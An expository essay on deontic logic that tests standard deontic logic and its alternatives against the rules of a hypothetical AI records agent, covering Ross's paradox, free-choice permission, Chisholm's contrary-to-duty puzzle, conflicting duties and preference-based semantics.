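# Deontic logics for an AI agent's permissions and obligations, and whether facts alone may yield duties

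## What a logic of obligation and permission is

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It covers what follows from statements that someone must or may do something, and which such statements are inconsistent with each other. The name comes from a Greek word for what is binding. By the tenth century, thinkers in the Islamic world were comparing "obligatory" with "necessary" and "permitted" with "possible", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). Symbolic systems came much later. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published one in 1926, but it had a fatal defect. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it failed to distinguish what ought to be the case from what is the case. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made a fresh start in a 1951 paper, and the present field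 grew out of it.

Part of the current interest in deontic logic comes from artificial intelligence. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) is motivated by the spread of AI systems into domains governed by legal, organisational or ethical norms, and describes deontic logics as still the principal tool for reasoning about such norms. An invented example is the records agent, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by calling software tools) that handles a company's customer records. It must keep each record inside the company, send a breach notice if a record gets out, and send a report once a month. Someone could write these rules in English in the agent's instructions and leave the language model that drives it to apply them.

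In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on telling a language model about a rule, because this does not guarantee that the model will comply. They place a separate logic engine between the agent and its tools, and write the rules in a language that has obligations as well as permissions and prohibitions. The engine can then compute what follows from the rules. In one of their examples, permission to install software on a company machine carries a duty to notify the chief information security officer, and the engine registers the duty when it permits the installation. Policies in Rego and Cedar, two widely used policy languages, determine only whether an action is allowed, so a policy author has to assemble the duty by hand from separate checks. When one rule bans the export of data and another permits it,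 the engine resolves the conflict using a stated priority between them. Each decision is logged with the rule that matched and the version of the rules then in effect, so that somebody can later explain it.

The evidence for all this is a prototype and a set of worked examples, not a deployed system. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their language lacks static analysis, a check for conflicts before the agent runs. A logic with explicit axioms is suited to that check, because two rules conflict if a contradiction follows from them, and a program can search for the contradiction.

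### The operators and the standard system

Three operators carry the vocabulary. Op reads "it is obligatory that p", Pp "it is permitted that p", and Fp "it is forbidden that p", where p stands for any sentence. One operator is enough to define the other two. With ¬ for "not":

- Pp means ¬O¬p: there is no duty that not-p.
- Fp means O¬p: there is a duty that not-p.

Let k stand for "the record stays inside the company", b for "the agent sends a breach notice" and m for "the agent sends the monthly report". The first rule is then Ok, or F¬k when stated as a prohibition. A proposition p is optional when neither p nor not-p is obligatory.

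Not every rule takes this form. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that learn by trial and reward, uses the same three operators for regulative norms, which oblige, permit or forbid. It distinguishes these from constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. For example, a rule that an email to a contractor counts as letting a record out of the company would be a constitutive norm. A designer has to write this rule down somewhere, even though it contains no O, P or F.

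Standard deontic logic (SDL) takes ordinary propositional logic, with all its tautologies and the rule of modus ponens (from p and "if p then q", infer q), and adds three principles about O. Logicians also know it as KD, after the first two of these:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, then so is its "then" part.
- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden or, what comes to the same, whatever is obligatory is permitted.
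- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, then Op is a theorem.

A short derivation shows how a program would use them. Suppose the company has issued one rule, O(k ∧ m), which requires keeping the record and sending the report. The sentence (k ∧ m) → k is a tautology, so necessitation gives O((k ∧ m) → k). From this, K gives O(k ∧ m) → Ok, and modus ponens gives Ok. The same steps derive Oq from Op whenever p → q is a theorem. In SDL, then, whatever logically follows from fulfilling a duty is also a duty, and the designer need not list these consequences. D makes conflicting duties inconsistent. If one department's rules yield Ok and another's yield O¬k, D derives ¬O¬k from the first, which contradicts the second.

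Each of the three principles can be disputed. Necessitation makes it obligatory that the agent's log is either full or not full, a "duty" that nobody could breach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the rule as largely a convenience that keeps SDL within a well-studied family of modal logics (logics of necessity, possibility and their relatives), and reports that few have defended it on its merits. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) lists SDL's well-known paradoxes and its poor handling of exceptions and context as limitations. SDL deliberately omits the principle Op → p, the counterpart of "if it is necessary that p, then p", because it would mean that agents never violate their obligations.

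The semantics defines O using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. For each world w, it specifies which worlds are acceptable alternatives to w, meaning ideal worlds where everything obligatory at w is done. Op is true at w when p is true at every acceptable alternative, Pp when p is true at one or more, and Fp when p is true at none. Every world must have at least one acceptable alternative. This condition is called seriality, and D depends on it. Seriality guarantees that w has some acceptable alternative v. If Op and O¬p were both true at w, then p and ¬p would both be true at v, which is impossible.

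Suppose the company has issued the rule about keeping records but has not yet said anything about reports. Three worlds are enough to model this.

| World | k (record stays in) | m (report sent) | Acceptable alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | false | false | w2, w3 |
| w2 | true | true | w2, w3 |
| w3 | true | false | w2, w3 |

The formula Ok ∧ ¬k is true at w1. The worlds acceptable from w1 are w2 and w3, and k is true at both, so Ok is true at w1, while k is false at w1 itself. The formula describes a violation, since the record ought to have stayed in and did not. The report is optional at w1, because m is true at w2 and false at w3, so Pm is true and Om is false. If the company now issues its rule about reports, w3 stops being acceptable from any of the three worlds. Only w2 remains, so Om becomes true at w1.

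### Norms, and statements that a norm is in force

In that last step the company issued a norm, which made a normative proposition true. An authority issues a norm, and agents obey it or violate it. A normative proposition reports that a norm is in force, and is true or false. Goranko, in *How deontic logic ought to be*, illustrates the difference with the words "Parking here is forbidden". A traffic officer who says them may be laying down a prohibition, whereas a passer-by is passing on information. His formal language includes an expression InForce(N), which turns a norm N into the proposition that N is in force. Some philosophers doubt that the distinction is so sharp, since an official who says "You may park here" perhaps grants the permission and thereby makes her own sentence true.

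For the records agent, the distinction separates two kinds of failure. If a record leaks, the agent has violated a norm, but the entry "Ok" in its list of current duties is still correct. If the company withdrew the rule yesterday and the list still contains "Ok", the entry is false, although nobody has violated anything.

Since Op has a truth value at each world, SDL's semantics fits normative propositions. In 1937, the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen posed a dilemma about whether there can also be a logic of the norms themselves. On the usual definition, a conclusion follows from premises if it cannot be false while they are true. Norms are neither true nor false, so no norm can follow from anything, and a logic of norms is impossible. Yet some inferences between norms look perfectly good. Hansen's *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* discusses at length the German philosopher Walter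 Dubislav's example, "Thou shalt not kill; therefore Cain shall not kill Abel."

One reply is that norms do have truth values. The Polish logician Jerzy Kalinowski pointed out that ordinary people call it true that slander is prohibited, and would still do so whatever a legislature enacted. Hansen objects that this confuses a norm's being true with a society's recognizing it as valid, and adds that Kalinowski did not extend the claim to plain commands.

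Dubislav's own reply, which Jørgensen endorsed, was to use the logic of descriptions. His method describes the state of affairs in which everyone has obeyed a command, infers a further description by ordinary logic, and turns that description back into a command. The command that no human being kill another thus yields the command that Cain not kill Abel, because if no human being kills another, Cain does not kill Abel. Dubislav also allowed true factual sentences as extra premises. Hansen cites a case against inferences of this kind, in which someone is ordered to support his aged parents and can do so only by robbing somebody, so the method yields an order to rob.

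Others instead give up the definition of inference as passing truth from premises to conclusion. Von Wright held at one stage that logic has a wider reach than truth, though Goranko recounts that he changed his mind more than once. Input/output logic, developed by David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre, derives duties from norms using rules that do not work by preserving truth.

Hansen accepts the negative half of the dilemma, that there is no logic of commands. He argues that none is needed, because a logic of true or false statements about what given commands require can account for all the reasoning that people actually do with them. Goranko wants both kinds of logic, with norms and propositions as separate kinds of expression in one language.

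Hansen's reading gives a designer much of what they need, because before it acts the agent has to establish whether a rule in force forbids the act, and that question has a true or false answer. But the reading leaves some choices to the designer. If the company has issued only the combined order O(k ∧ m), the rulebook contains no separate order to keep the record in. A designer who adopts K and necessitation has decided to treat that duty as holding anyway.

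### Facts, duties and sentences that mix them

A factual sentence, such as k or "if the log is full, the agent sends no report", contains no deontic operator. In a deontic sentence, such as Ok or Pm ∧ ¬Fb, every factual part lies within the scope of a deontic operator. A mixed sentence joins a factual part and a deontic part with a connective, as in k ∨ Ob ("the record stays inside the company, or the agent must send a breach notice") and ¬k → Ob. The classification depends only on form, so "The company's handbook contains a rule about records" is factual even though it is about a norm, because it contains no deontic operator.

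Much everyday reasoning about duties combines a norm with a fact. Goranko gives the example of a building in which smoking is forbidden: Chuck Norris is in the building, therefore he is not allowed to smoke there. When the norm is conditional, imposing a duty or granting a permission if some condition holds, the step from the condition to the duty has the name factual detachment. Writing O(q|p) for "if p, then it is obligatory that q", the rule is:

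- From p and O(q|p), infer Oq.

After a leak, the records agent uses factual detachment. From the fact of the leak, ¬k, and the conditional norm that it ought to send a notice if there is a leak, O(b|¬k), it infers that it ought to send the notice, Ob, and does so. The leak triggers the duty, but the inference also depends on the conditional norm, which was already a premise.

An is-ought inference goes from purely factual premises to a conclusion that contains a deontic operator. An agent would make one if it concluded "the agent must send a breach notice" from "the record has left the company", with no rule about notices among its premises. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré held in 1913, as Hansen reports, that premises in the indicative yield only conclusions in the indicative, so an imperative conclusion needs at least one imperative premise.

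The classical source for this view is a paragraph in Book III of David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature*. The paragraph circulates under the title *An Observation which may be found of some importance*. Hume observes that writers on morals pass imperceptibly to sentences with "ought" and "ought not". Since the word expresses a new relation, he asks them to explain "how this new relation can be a deduction from others" entirely different from it, which seems inconceivable to him. Philosophers usually draw from the passage the thesis that nobody can validly infer an "ought" from an "is".

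Ordinary propositional logic, meanwhile, contains the rule of disjunction introduction: from A, infer "A or B", for any B whatever. Put k for A and Ob for B, and the rule gives:

- k; therefore k ∨ Ob.

The premise is a factual sentence, and the conclusion contains the obligation operator O. The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior based a dilemma on inferences of this kind in 1960.

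## Writing down an agent's rules and testing the standard logic on them

Disjunction introduction also causes trouble inside the scope of O, where the premise is already a duty. A designer runs into this early, when translating a handful of ordinary rules into SDL. The translation is still worth attempting because SDL is easy to encode in theorem provers (programs that search for proofs), as Libal and Pascucci (2018) note in *Automated Reasoning in Normative Detachment Structures with Ideal Conditions*. They add that SDL has seemingly insurmountable difficulties with some very common situations. The records agent's rules alone raise most of these difficulties.

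### The rules and the tests

The company gives the agent six rules. Each letter stands for a sentence about one record, or about one month's report.

- The keep-in rule: the agent must keep the record inside the company (k).
- The no-notice rule: if the record stays inside, the agent must not send a breach notice (b).
- The notice rule: if the record gets out, the agent must send a breach notice.
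- The court-order rule: if there is a court order (c), the agent may send the record out.
- The closed-record rule: the agent may delete (d) or archive (a) a closed record.
- The report rule: the agent must send the monthly report (m).

The keep-in rule, the closed-record rule and the report rule can be written directly in SDL as Ok, P(d ∨ a) and Om. The conditional rules are harder, since the designer has to decide whether O applies to the whole conditional or only to its "then" part.

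The notice rule imposes a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that takes effect when another duty is violated. Such rules are common. Libal and Pascucci take an example from the travel guidelines of Porto's public transport company, under which passengers should have a ticket ready before boarding, and those who do not must buy one immediately after boarding. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum give a software example in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, where there should be no error, but if there is one, there should be a warning. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) write in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* that such examples are always the first benchmark for a new deontic logic.

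Each test below gives an inference that a suitable logic must yield or block, and the mistake the agent would make if the logic failed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists requirements that the logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones set for any treatment of contrary-to-duty obligations, and the tests about leaks draw on these.

- Violation: Ok and ¬k must be consistent. Otherwise the agent could not record that it had broken a rule.
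- Ross: Om must not yield O(m ∨ d). If it does, the agent may count a deletion as a way of doing its duty about the report.
- Free choice: P(d ∨ a) must yield both Pd and Pa. If it does not, the agent has a permission it cannot use, and either leaves closed records untouched or asks a person every time.
- Spreading permission: Pa must not yield P¬k. If it does, leave to archive one file becomes leave to send customer records anywhere.
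- Consistency after a leak: the keep-in, no-notice and notice rules must not contradict each other once ¬k is true. If they do, the reasoning engine stops, or approves anything, at the moment when the company most needs it.
- Independence: none of these rules may follow from the others and the facts. A rule that does follow adds nothing, and the agent would behave the same if the company deleted it.
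- Notice: after a leak Ob must follow, and O¬b must not. Otherwise the customer may never hear of the leak.
- Oddity: after a leak, O(k ∧ b) must not follow. This would be a duty to keep the record in and also announce that it got out.
- Conflict: Ob and O¬b together must not yield Od. If they do, one clash between two departments could set the agent deleting files.
- Court order: when c is true, P¬k must follow without contradiction. Otherwise the agent obstructs a court.

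Inferences from purely factual premises, such as the one from k to k ∨ Ob, need tests of their own.

SDL passes the violation test because Ok ∧ ¬k can be true, as it was at w1 in the three-world model. Meyer and colleagues consider this ability to represent violations the main reason to use deontic logic in information systems. A library cannot control its borrowers, so its database must be able to record that a book is overdue and mark this as a violation. In their example, the violation then triggers a new duty to pay a two-dollar fine.

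### Ross's paradox

In SDL a short derivation leads from the report rule to a duty that mentions deletion:

1. m → (m ∨ d) is a tautology.
2. O(m → (m ∨ d)), from line 1 by necessitation.
3. Om → O(m ∨ d), from line 2 by K and modus ponens.
4. O(m ∨ d), from line 3 and the report rule Om.

The difficulty goes back to Alf Ross's paper *Imperatives and Logic* (1941). According to Danielsson's *Alf Ross igen* (2008), Ross thought it obvious that the command "Post the letter!" does not yield "Post the letter or burn it!" Danielsson adds that had von Wright agreed, deontic logic would probably look very different today, if it existed at all. The derivation needs only the principle that whatever follows from fulfilling a duty is also a duty, and without that principle not much remains of von Wright's 1951 system or of SDL.

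Suppose the mail server is down and the report does not go out. Whether the agent must then delete a record depends on a further principle. Persson (2008), in *Alf Ross' paradox*, states the two principles from which Danielsson's discussion starts. The first is that if you ought to do something, and in doing it you necessarily do something else, you ought to do that too. The second is that if you ought to do A or B, and you do not do A, you ought to do B. Together they imply that if you ought to post a letter and do not post it, you ought to burn it.

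SDL contains a version of the former principle but lacks the latter. Take a world where the agent sends no report, and let its only acceptable alternative be a world where the agent sends the report and deletes nothing. In the first world, Om, O(m ∨ d) and ¬m are all true, and Od is false, so the agent never acquires a duty to delete. Persson (2009) argues in a later reply, *Svar till Danielsson om Alf Ross' paradox*, that "burn it" would follow only if "you ought to post the letter or burn it" meant that neither alternative has priority over the other and that both have priority over everything else. The ordinary sentence does not mean that, since one can add "but preferably post it" without contradiction, and O(m ∨ d) does not mean it in SDL either.

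This partly defends SDL, and the usual further defence is that the inference is valid but its conclusion is odd to assert. Someone who knows the report is due, but says only that the agent must send the report or delete a record, suggests that either would do. Pigozzi and van der Torre say the paradox is typically viewed this way, as a side effect of how people interpret "or". Danielsson attributes such a defence to the Swedish logician Per Lindström: "post it or burn it" is true, but nobody should say it where burning is not a permitted alternative. Danielsson objects that the account must then treat "post the letter or give warning that you won't" the same way whenever giving warning is not permitted either, which in some situations does not sound reasonable. Lindström (2008), in *Ross' och Priors paradoxer*, replies that Danielsson has misread his proposal.

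The defence has a gap when a program, rather than a person, draws the conclusions. If the engine keeps Om on its list, that duty still shows as unfulfilled after a deletion, so deriving O(m ∨ d) does no harm. But if the engine passes only O(m ∨ d) to a second agent that carries out tasks, that agent can delete a record and report success. The designer then has to ensure that the engine passes on only its strongest duties, since nothing in SDL does this.

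Meyer and colleagues defend SDL more broadly by reading Op as "ideally, p". They claim that on this reading every paradox except Chisholm's stops being a problem. In Ross's inference, for example, if the agent sends the report in every ideal state, then it is trivially true that in every ideal state it sends the report or deletes a record. The reading suits rules about the states of a database, but it suits the records agent less well because most of its rules concern what it does. Meyer and colleagues also consider SDL's treatment of O inadequate for obligations to act, and they build a separate logic in which an action is forbidden if it leads to a state of violation. Ross's inference is valid in that logic too.

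### A permission to delete or archive

An employee who reads "the agent may delete or archive a closed record" takes this to mean that the agent may choose either action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a guest who is told that he may sleep on the sofa-bed or in the guest room naturally concludes that he may choose either one.

In SDL the conclusion does not follow. P(d ∨ a) means that d ∨ a is true in at least one acceptable alternative. If the only acceptable alternative is one in which the agent archives the record and does not delete it, then P(d ∨ a) and Pa are true while Pd is false. This happens because SDL defines permission as the absence of a prohibition, a definition Ross himself adopted in his later book *Directives and Norms* (1968). Under this definition, the closed-record rule means only that the company has left at least one of the two actions unforbidden.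 Reading O as "ideally" gives P(d ∨ a) a clear meaning, "some ideal state contains a deletion or an archiving", but the agent still does not know whether it may delete the record.

The obvious repair is to add the missing principle as an axiom:

- P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq).

The new axiom has disastrous results. The tautology ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p yields O¬(p ∨ q) → O¬p, by necessitation and K. Contraposing gives ¬O¬p → ¬O¬(p ∨ q), which by the definition of P is Pp → P(p ∨ q). This is Ross's inference for permissions, and it is harmless by itself. But with a for p and ¬k for q, it takes the agent from Pa to P(a ∨ ¬k), and the new axiom then gives P¬k, so permission to archive a file implies permission to send records out of the company.

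Any permission yields every other permission in this way, so the new axiom makes it provable that nothing is obligatory. But necessitation makes every tautology obligatory, so the extended system contradicts itself even before the company issues any rules.

A designer could avoid the axiom by writing the closed-record rule as Pd ∧ Pa, if the translator can tell when "or" offers a choice. More principled remedies change the meaning of P.

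### After a leak

Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher, published the puzzle about duties after a violation in 1963. In his example a man ought to go to help his neighbours, and it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming; but if he does not go, he ought not to tell them; and he does not go. The records agent is in the same position after a leak. The translation closest to Chisholm's wording is:

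1. Ok (the keep-in rule)
2. O(k → ¬b) (the no-notice rule)
3. ¬k → Ob (the notice rule)
4. ¬k (the fact of the leak)

By K, line 2 gives Ok → O¬b, and with line 1 this gives O¬b. Lines 3 and 4 give Ob by modus ponens. By D, Ob → ¬O¬b, so the agent's duties now contradict each other. But the English rules are consistent, and a new employee could follow them without noticing anything wrong.

A check of the rules before the agent starts work may miss this, because lines 1 to 3 are consistent on their own. But those lines also prove that the record has not leaked. Lines 1 and 2 give O¬b, from which D gives ¬Ob, and the contrapositive of line 3 then gives k. An engine reasoning in SDL could reach that conclusion without checking any logs, even when the record has leaked. The designer should therefore test the rules together with every fact that might arise, or look for factual sentences among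 their consequences.

The two conditional rules have the same form in English, but lines 2 and 3 place O differently. Moving O to write the no-notice rule as k → O¬b removes the contradiction, but the new formula follows from ¬k alone, because a conditional in propositional logic is true whenever its "if" part is false. The formula k → Ob follows from ¬k for the same reason. After a leak, SDL therefore yields both the company's rule, "if the record stays in, send no notice", and its opposite, "if the record stays in, send a notice". Someone who later asks the engine what the agent should have done had the record stayed in would get both answers.

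Writing the notice rule as O(¬k → b) fails in another way. Since ¬k → b is equivalent to k ∨ b, O(¬k → b) follows from Ok by Ross's inference, and so does O(¬k → d). This is a practical problem, because the logic then doesn't distinguish a rule the company needs from one it never issued. The rule also no longer works, since K yields Ob from it only when combined with O¬k, a duty to let the record out.

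| No-notice rule | Notice rule | Consistent after a leak? | Independent? | What follows about the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O(k → ¬b) | ¬k → Ob | No | Yes | Both Ob and O¬b |
| k → O¬b | ¬k → Ob | Yes | No, the no-notice rule follows from ¬k | Ob, and also O(k ∧ b) |
| O(k → ¬b) | O(¬k → b) | Yes | No, the notice rule follows from Ok | O¬b |
| k → O¬b | O(¬k → b) | Yes | No, both follow | Neither Ob nor O¬b |

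With O in front of both conditionals, the agent has a duty to say nothing about the leak, which is the worst outcome of the four. With k → O¬b and O(¬k → b), it has no duty either way. Only the combination of k → O¬b and ¬k → Ob gives it a duty to send the notice without a contradiction, but this combination fails the oddity test. SDL derives O(k ∧ b) from Ok and Ob, because necessitation and K turn the tautology k → (b → (k ∧ b)) into Ok → (Ob → O(k ∧ b)). In every ideal world, then, the record stays inside and the customer receives a notice about a leak that never happened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this result the "pragmatic oddity". Pigozzi and van der Torre show that a designer can restore independence by placing a necessity operator in front of both conditionals, but the oddity remains.

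Other wordings of the notice rule do no better. "The agent ought to notify the customer whose record has leaked" seems to translate to O(¬k ∧ b). Since ¬k ∧ b implies ¬k, SDL derives O¬k, a duty to leak the record. This is a version of Prior's Good Samaritan paradox, in which a duty to help a man who has been robbed implies that the robbery ought to have happened.

A rule about how to break another rule has the same effect. Suppose the company adds that if a record does go out, the agent must send it encrypted. Sending a record encrypted entails sending it, so after a leak the duty to send it encrypted yields a duty to send it, which contradicts the rule to keep records in. In James Forrester's original 1984 example, someone who commits murder ought to do it gently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can avoid the contradiction either by reading the conditional so that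 modus ponens fails for it or by giving up the rule that takes Op to Oq whenever q follows from p.

Few people defend SDL on this issue. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no independent reason to think that the English rules really are inconsistent or redundant. Meyer and colleagues excuse SDL's other problems but make an exception for contrary-to-duty rules, which they say it is imperative to specify properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports almost universal agreement that combining a one-place O with the "if ... then" of propositional logic cannot express such rules. Most remedies replace the conditional or use more than one O.

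### Conflicting duties and the court order

Suppose the legal department tells the agent to send a breach notice, and the police, who are investigating, tell it not to. Its list now contains Ob and O¬b, and D makes the list inconsistent. This inconsistency is useful because it shows that somebody must decide between the two orders, but it is wrong as a description of the situation, since people do incur conflicting duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who promises one friend that he will meet Jones and another that he will not. His position is awkward, but it can be described without contradiction.

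Dropping D lets the two duties stand together, and the result is no better. Let q be any sentence at all:

1. ¬b → (b → q) is a tautology.
2. O¬b → O(b → q), from line 1 by necessitation and K.
3. O(b → q), from line 2 and O¬b.
4. Ob → Oq, from line 3 by K.
5. Oq, from line 4 and Ob.

The proof does not use D. If q is d, the agent must delete the closed record, and if q is ¬k, it must send the record out. Hilpinen and McNamara, in *Deontic Logic: A Historical Survey and Introduction*, call this deontic explosion, and judge that a system that allowed conflicts but also this explosion would be "utterly useless" when a conflict arose. In terms of possible worlds, no world can satisfy both b and ¬b, so Ob and O¬b are true together only where there are no acceptable alternatives. Every sentence is then true at every acceptable alternative, because there are none at which it could be false, so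 everything is both obligatory and forbidden, and nothing is permitted.

Hilpinen and McNamara also show that K and necessitation make Op ∧ O¬p equivalent to a single duty to bring about a contradiction. But the two differ, because each of the orders about the notice is easy to carry out by itself, while nobody could carry out a single order to send the notice and not send it. Logics that tolerate conflicts have to distinguish the two, usually by weakening one of the principles in the derivation. Nair, in *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*, argues that no deontic logic can fully make sense of how people reason with conflicting duties, and turns instead to the reasons that explain those duties.

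With the court-order rule, the problem arises within the company's own rulebook. The rule's natural translation is c → P¬k. When an order arrives, c is true and P¬k follows. By the definition of P, P¬k is ¬O¬¬k, which is equivalent to ¬Ok and so contradicts the keep-in rule, Ok. As with the leak, the contradiction appears only once the fact is added. Even before then, SDL derives ¬c from Ok and c → P¬k, so the rules prove that no court has issued an order, a factual conclusion they should not support.

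The designer can avoid this by rewriting the keep-in rule as ¬c → Ok. The agent then passes the test, but it must establish that there is no court order before it can derive its duty to keep the record in. The designer must also rewrite the rule for each further exception, such as one for a regulator or for a customer who asks for her own file. People would ordinarily say that the general rule stands and the court order overrides it, but SDL cannot rank one duty above another.

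### The results

The leak tests in the table use the translation closest to Chisholm's wording, O(k → ¬b) and ¬k → Ob.

| Test | What a suitable logic must do | SDL's result |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Allow Ok and ¬k together | Pass |
| Ross | Not derive O(m ∨ d) from Om | Fail, though Od does not follow after a missed report |
| Free choice | Derive Pd and Pa from P(d ∨ a) | Fail |
| Spreading permission | Not derive P¬k from Pa | Pass, but fail if the free choice axiom is added |
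| Consistency after a leak | Derive no contradiction from the three rules and ¬k | Fail; the other three translations pass |
| Independence | Keep each rule underivable from the rest | Pass; the other three translations fail |
| Notice | Derive Ob and not O¬b after a leak | Fail; only k → O¬b with ¬k → Ob passes |
| Oddity | Not derive O(k ∧ b) after a leak | Fail; passes only if the notice rule is O(¬k → b) |
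| Conflict | Not derive Od from Ob and O¬b | Fail, with or without D |
| Court order | Derive P¬k from c without contradiction | Fail, unless the designer writes the exception into the keep-in rule |

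## Choosing a logic for conditional duties and duties after a violation

The records agent's difficulties after a leak came from writing its conditional rules with a one-place O and the "if ... then" of propositional logic. Two families of logics replace that combination. Preference-based logics rank possible worlds from better to worse, and treat "if p, then it is obligatory that q" as a single formula about the best worlds where p is true. Input/output logic treats each norm as an instruction for producing a duty from a fact, and applies the norms to the agent's facts to calculate its duties. Both have versions in which the keep-in, no-notice and notice rules are consistent with a leak, but they differ in how the agent derives its duty to send the notice.

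### Ranking worlds from better to worse

SDL sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains why two categories are too few. An agent that violates one duty and then fulfills the duty arising from that violation brings about an imperfect world, but a better one than if it had neglected both.

The logician Bengt Hansson proposed a finer ranking in 1969. He had in mind a person who can no longer undo a violation and has to "make the best out of the sad circumstances" (quoted by Pigozzi and van der Torre). His conditional obligation O(B|A) is dyadic, meaning that the operator takes two sentences. It is true when B holds in all the best worlds where A is true, meaning those that no other A-world is better than. The unconditional duty Ok is short for O(k|⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology, so it concerns the best worlds of all.

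Four worlds are enough for the records agent's rules about leaks.

| World | Record | Notice | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | k (stays in) | ¬b (none) | best |
| v2 | ¬k (gets out) | b (sent) | second |
| v3 | k (stays in) | b (sent) | last |
| v4 | ¬k (gets out) | ¬b (none) | last |

All three rules are true under this ranking:

- Ok (the keep-in rule): the best world overall is v1, and the record stays in there.
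- O(¬b|k) (the no-notice rule): the k-worlds are v1 and v3. The better one is v1, which has no notice.
- O(b|¬k) (the notice rule): the ¬k-worlds are v2 and v4. The better one is v2, which has a notice.

If the record leaks and the agent does nothing, v4 is the actual world. The sentence ¬k and the three rules are all true there, so Chisholm's set is consistent. The rules are also independent, because a different ranking can make any one of them false while the others stay true. Only the keep-in rule fails if v2 is ranked first, only the no-notice rule if v3 is ranked first, and only the notice rule if v4 is moved just above v2. To add a rule for an agent that leaks a record and sends no notice, such as a duty to alert a supervisor, we only need to split v4 into a better and a worse version.

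A ranking also settles questions that the rules leave open. The three rules require v1 to be the best world and v2 to be better than v4, but they don't determine where v3 belongs. Suppose the agent sends a notice by mistake while the record is safely inside. The worlds with a notice are v2 and v3, and v2 ranks higher, so O(¬k|b) is true, meaning that given that a notice has gone out, the record ought to get out too. A planner that acted on this would leak a record to make its notice accurate. In an example of the same form, Pigozzi and van der Torre put the counterpart of v3 second. With that order the records agent has O(k|b), as the company would want. A designer who ranks outcomes by hand therefore needs to check conditions that the rules don't cover.

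The logician Lennart Åqvist turned Hansson's idea into a series of modal logics. *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics* (Rozplokhas, 2024) sets out what each requires of the ranking. The weakest, E, requires nothing, so betterness may even run in a circle, with u better than v, v better than w, and w better than u. If a condition holds in only those three worlds, none of them is best, and every duty under that condition holds vacuously. The logic F prevents this by requiring a best A-world whenever there is any A-world, which rules out contradictory duties under a condition that can be true. A later addition, F+(CM), also requires betterness to be transitive, and G further requires any two worlds to be comparable. G coincides with one of the logics that the philosopher David Lewis devised for counterfactual conditionals. Rozplokhas notes that transitivity is controversial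 as a claim about goodness, which is why the weaker logics still matter. Giving each outcome a numbered rank, as in the table, automatically meets all of G's conditions.

### What follows from a ranking

After a leak, ¬k and O(b|¬k) are both true, but Ob is false and O¬b is true, because the best world overall, v1, contains no notice. Factual detachment therefore fails. Preference-based logics instead validate deontic detachment, which derives O¬b from Ok and O(¬b|k). As Pigozzi and van der Torre point out, a logic with both kinds of detachment would derive both Ob and O¬b from Chisholm's set.

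Read literally, this family fails the notice test. Rozplokhas observes that the truth of a conditional duty doesn't depend on the world where it is evaluated. The agent's duties are therefore the same in v4 as in v1, and the leak changes none of them. To use the logic, the agent must put everything it knows into the condition and ask what is obligatory given ¬k. The answer is b, so the agent sends the notice. Since Ok remains true, the agent can also record that it has broken the keep-in rule.

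All the systems surveyed in *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) contain the principle O(A|A). One instance is O(¬k|¬k), which says that, given that the record has leaked, it ought to have leaked. This is trivial if O(B|A) means "B holds in the best worlds where A is true", but it looks alarming in a list of duties. An engine should remove whatever the facts already settle before it passes on such a list.

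The monthly report raises a harder problem. The agent has the duty Om, and after a leak it needs to know whether O(m|¬k) holds. The ranking logics don't guarantee that it does. The best worlds overall may contain the report while the best leak worlds lack it, and then every rule is true but O(m|¬k) is false. *Dyadic obligations* (2024) names factual detachment and strengthening of the antecedent, the step from O(B|A) to O(B|A ∧ C), as the two laws that preference-based logics give up. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, warns that without any strengthening "obligations would fail as cues for action", because in practice a condition always comes with other circumstances.

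G allows some strengthening of a duty's condition. If O(B|A) holds and C is permitted given A, then O(B|A ∧ C) holds, because some of the best A-worlds are C-worlds, and those are the best worlds where A and C both hold. So if the log is allowed to be full, the duty to send the report still holds when it is full. But this inference doesn't apply to a leak, because the keep-in rule forbids leaks, and the agent most needs to know which of its other duties still hold after a violation.

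Parent solves this by calculating the ranking of worlds from the written rules. One world is at least as good as another if it violates only rules that the other also violates. A duty then still holds under any further condition that lets the agent fulfil it, unless a more specific rule overrides it. This gives O(m|¬k). The conclusions now depend on the whole set of rules, so a new rule can cancel an existing duty.

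The calculated ranking does not solve the problem of the mistaken notice. World v2 violates only the keep-in rule and v3 only the no-notice rule, so neither is at least as good as the other. Under Parent's truth condition for O, which allows incomparable worlds, both O(k|b) and O(¬k|b) are true unless the designer adds assumptions about what normally happens.

### Norms as pairs of conditions and duties

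Makinson and van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000. It represents a norm as a pair (a, x), meaning "if a, then x is obligatory". The pair is not a sentence and has no truth value. The three rules about leaks become (⊤, k), (k, ¬b) and (¬k, b).

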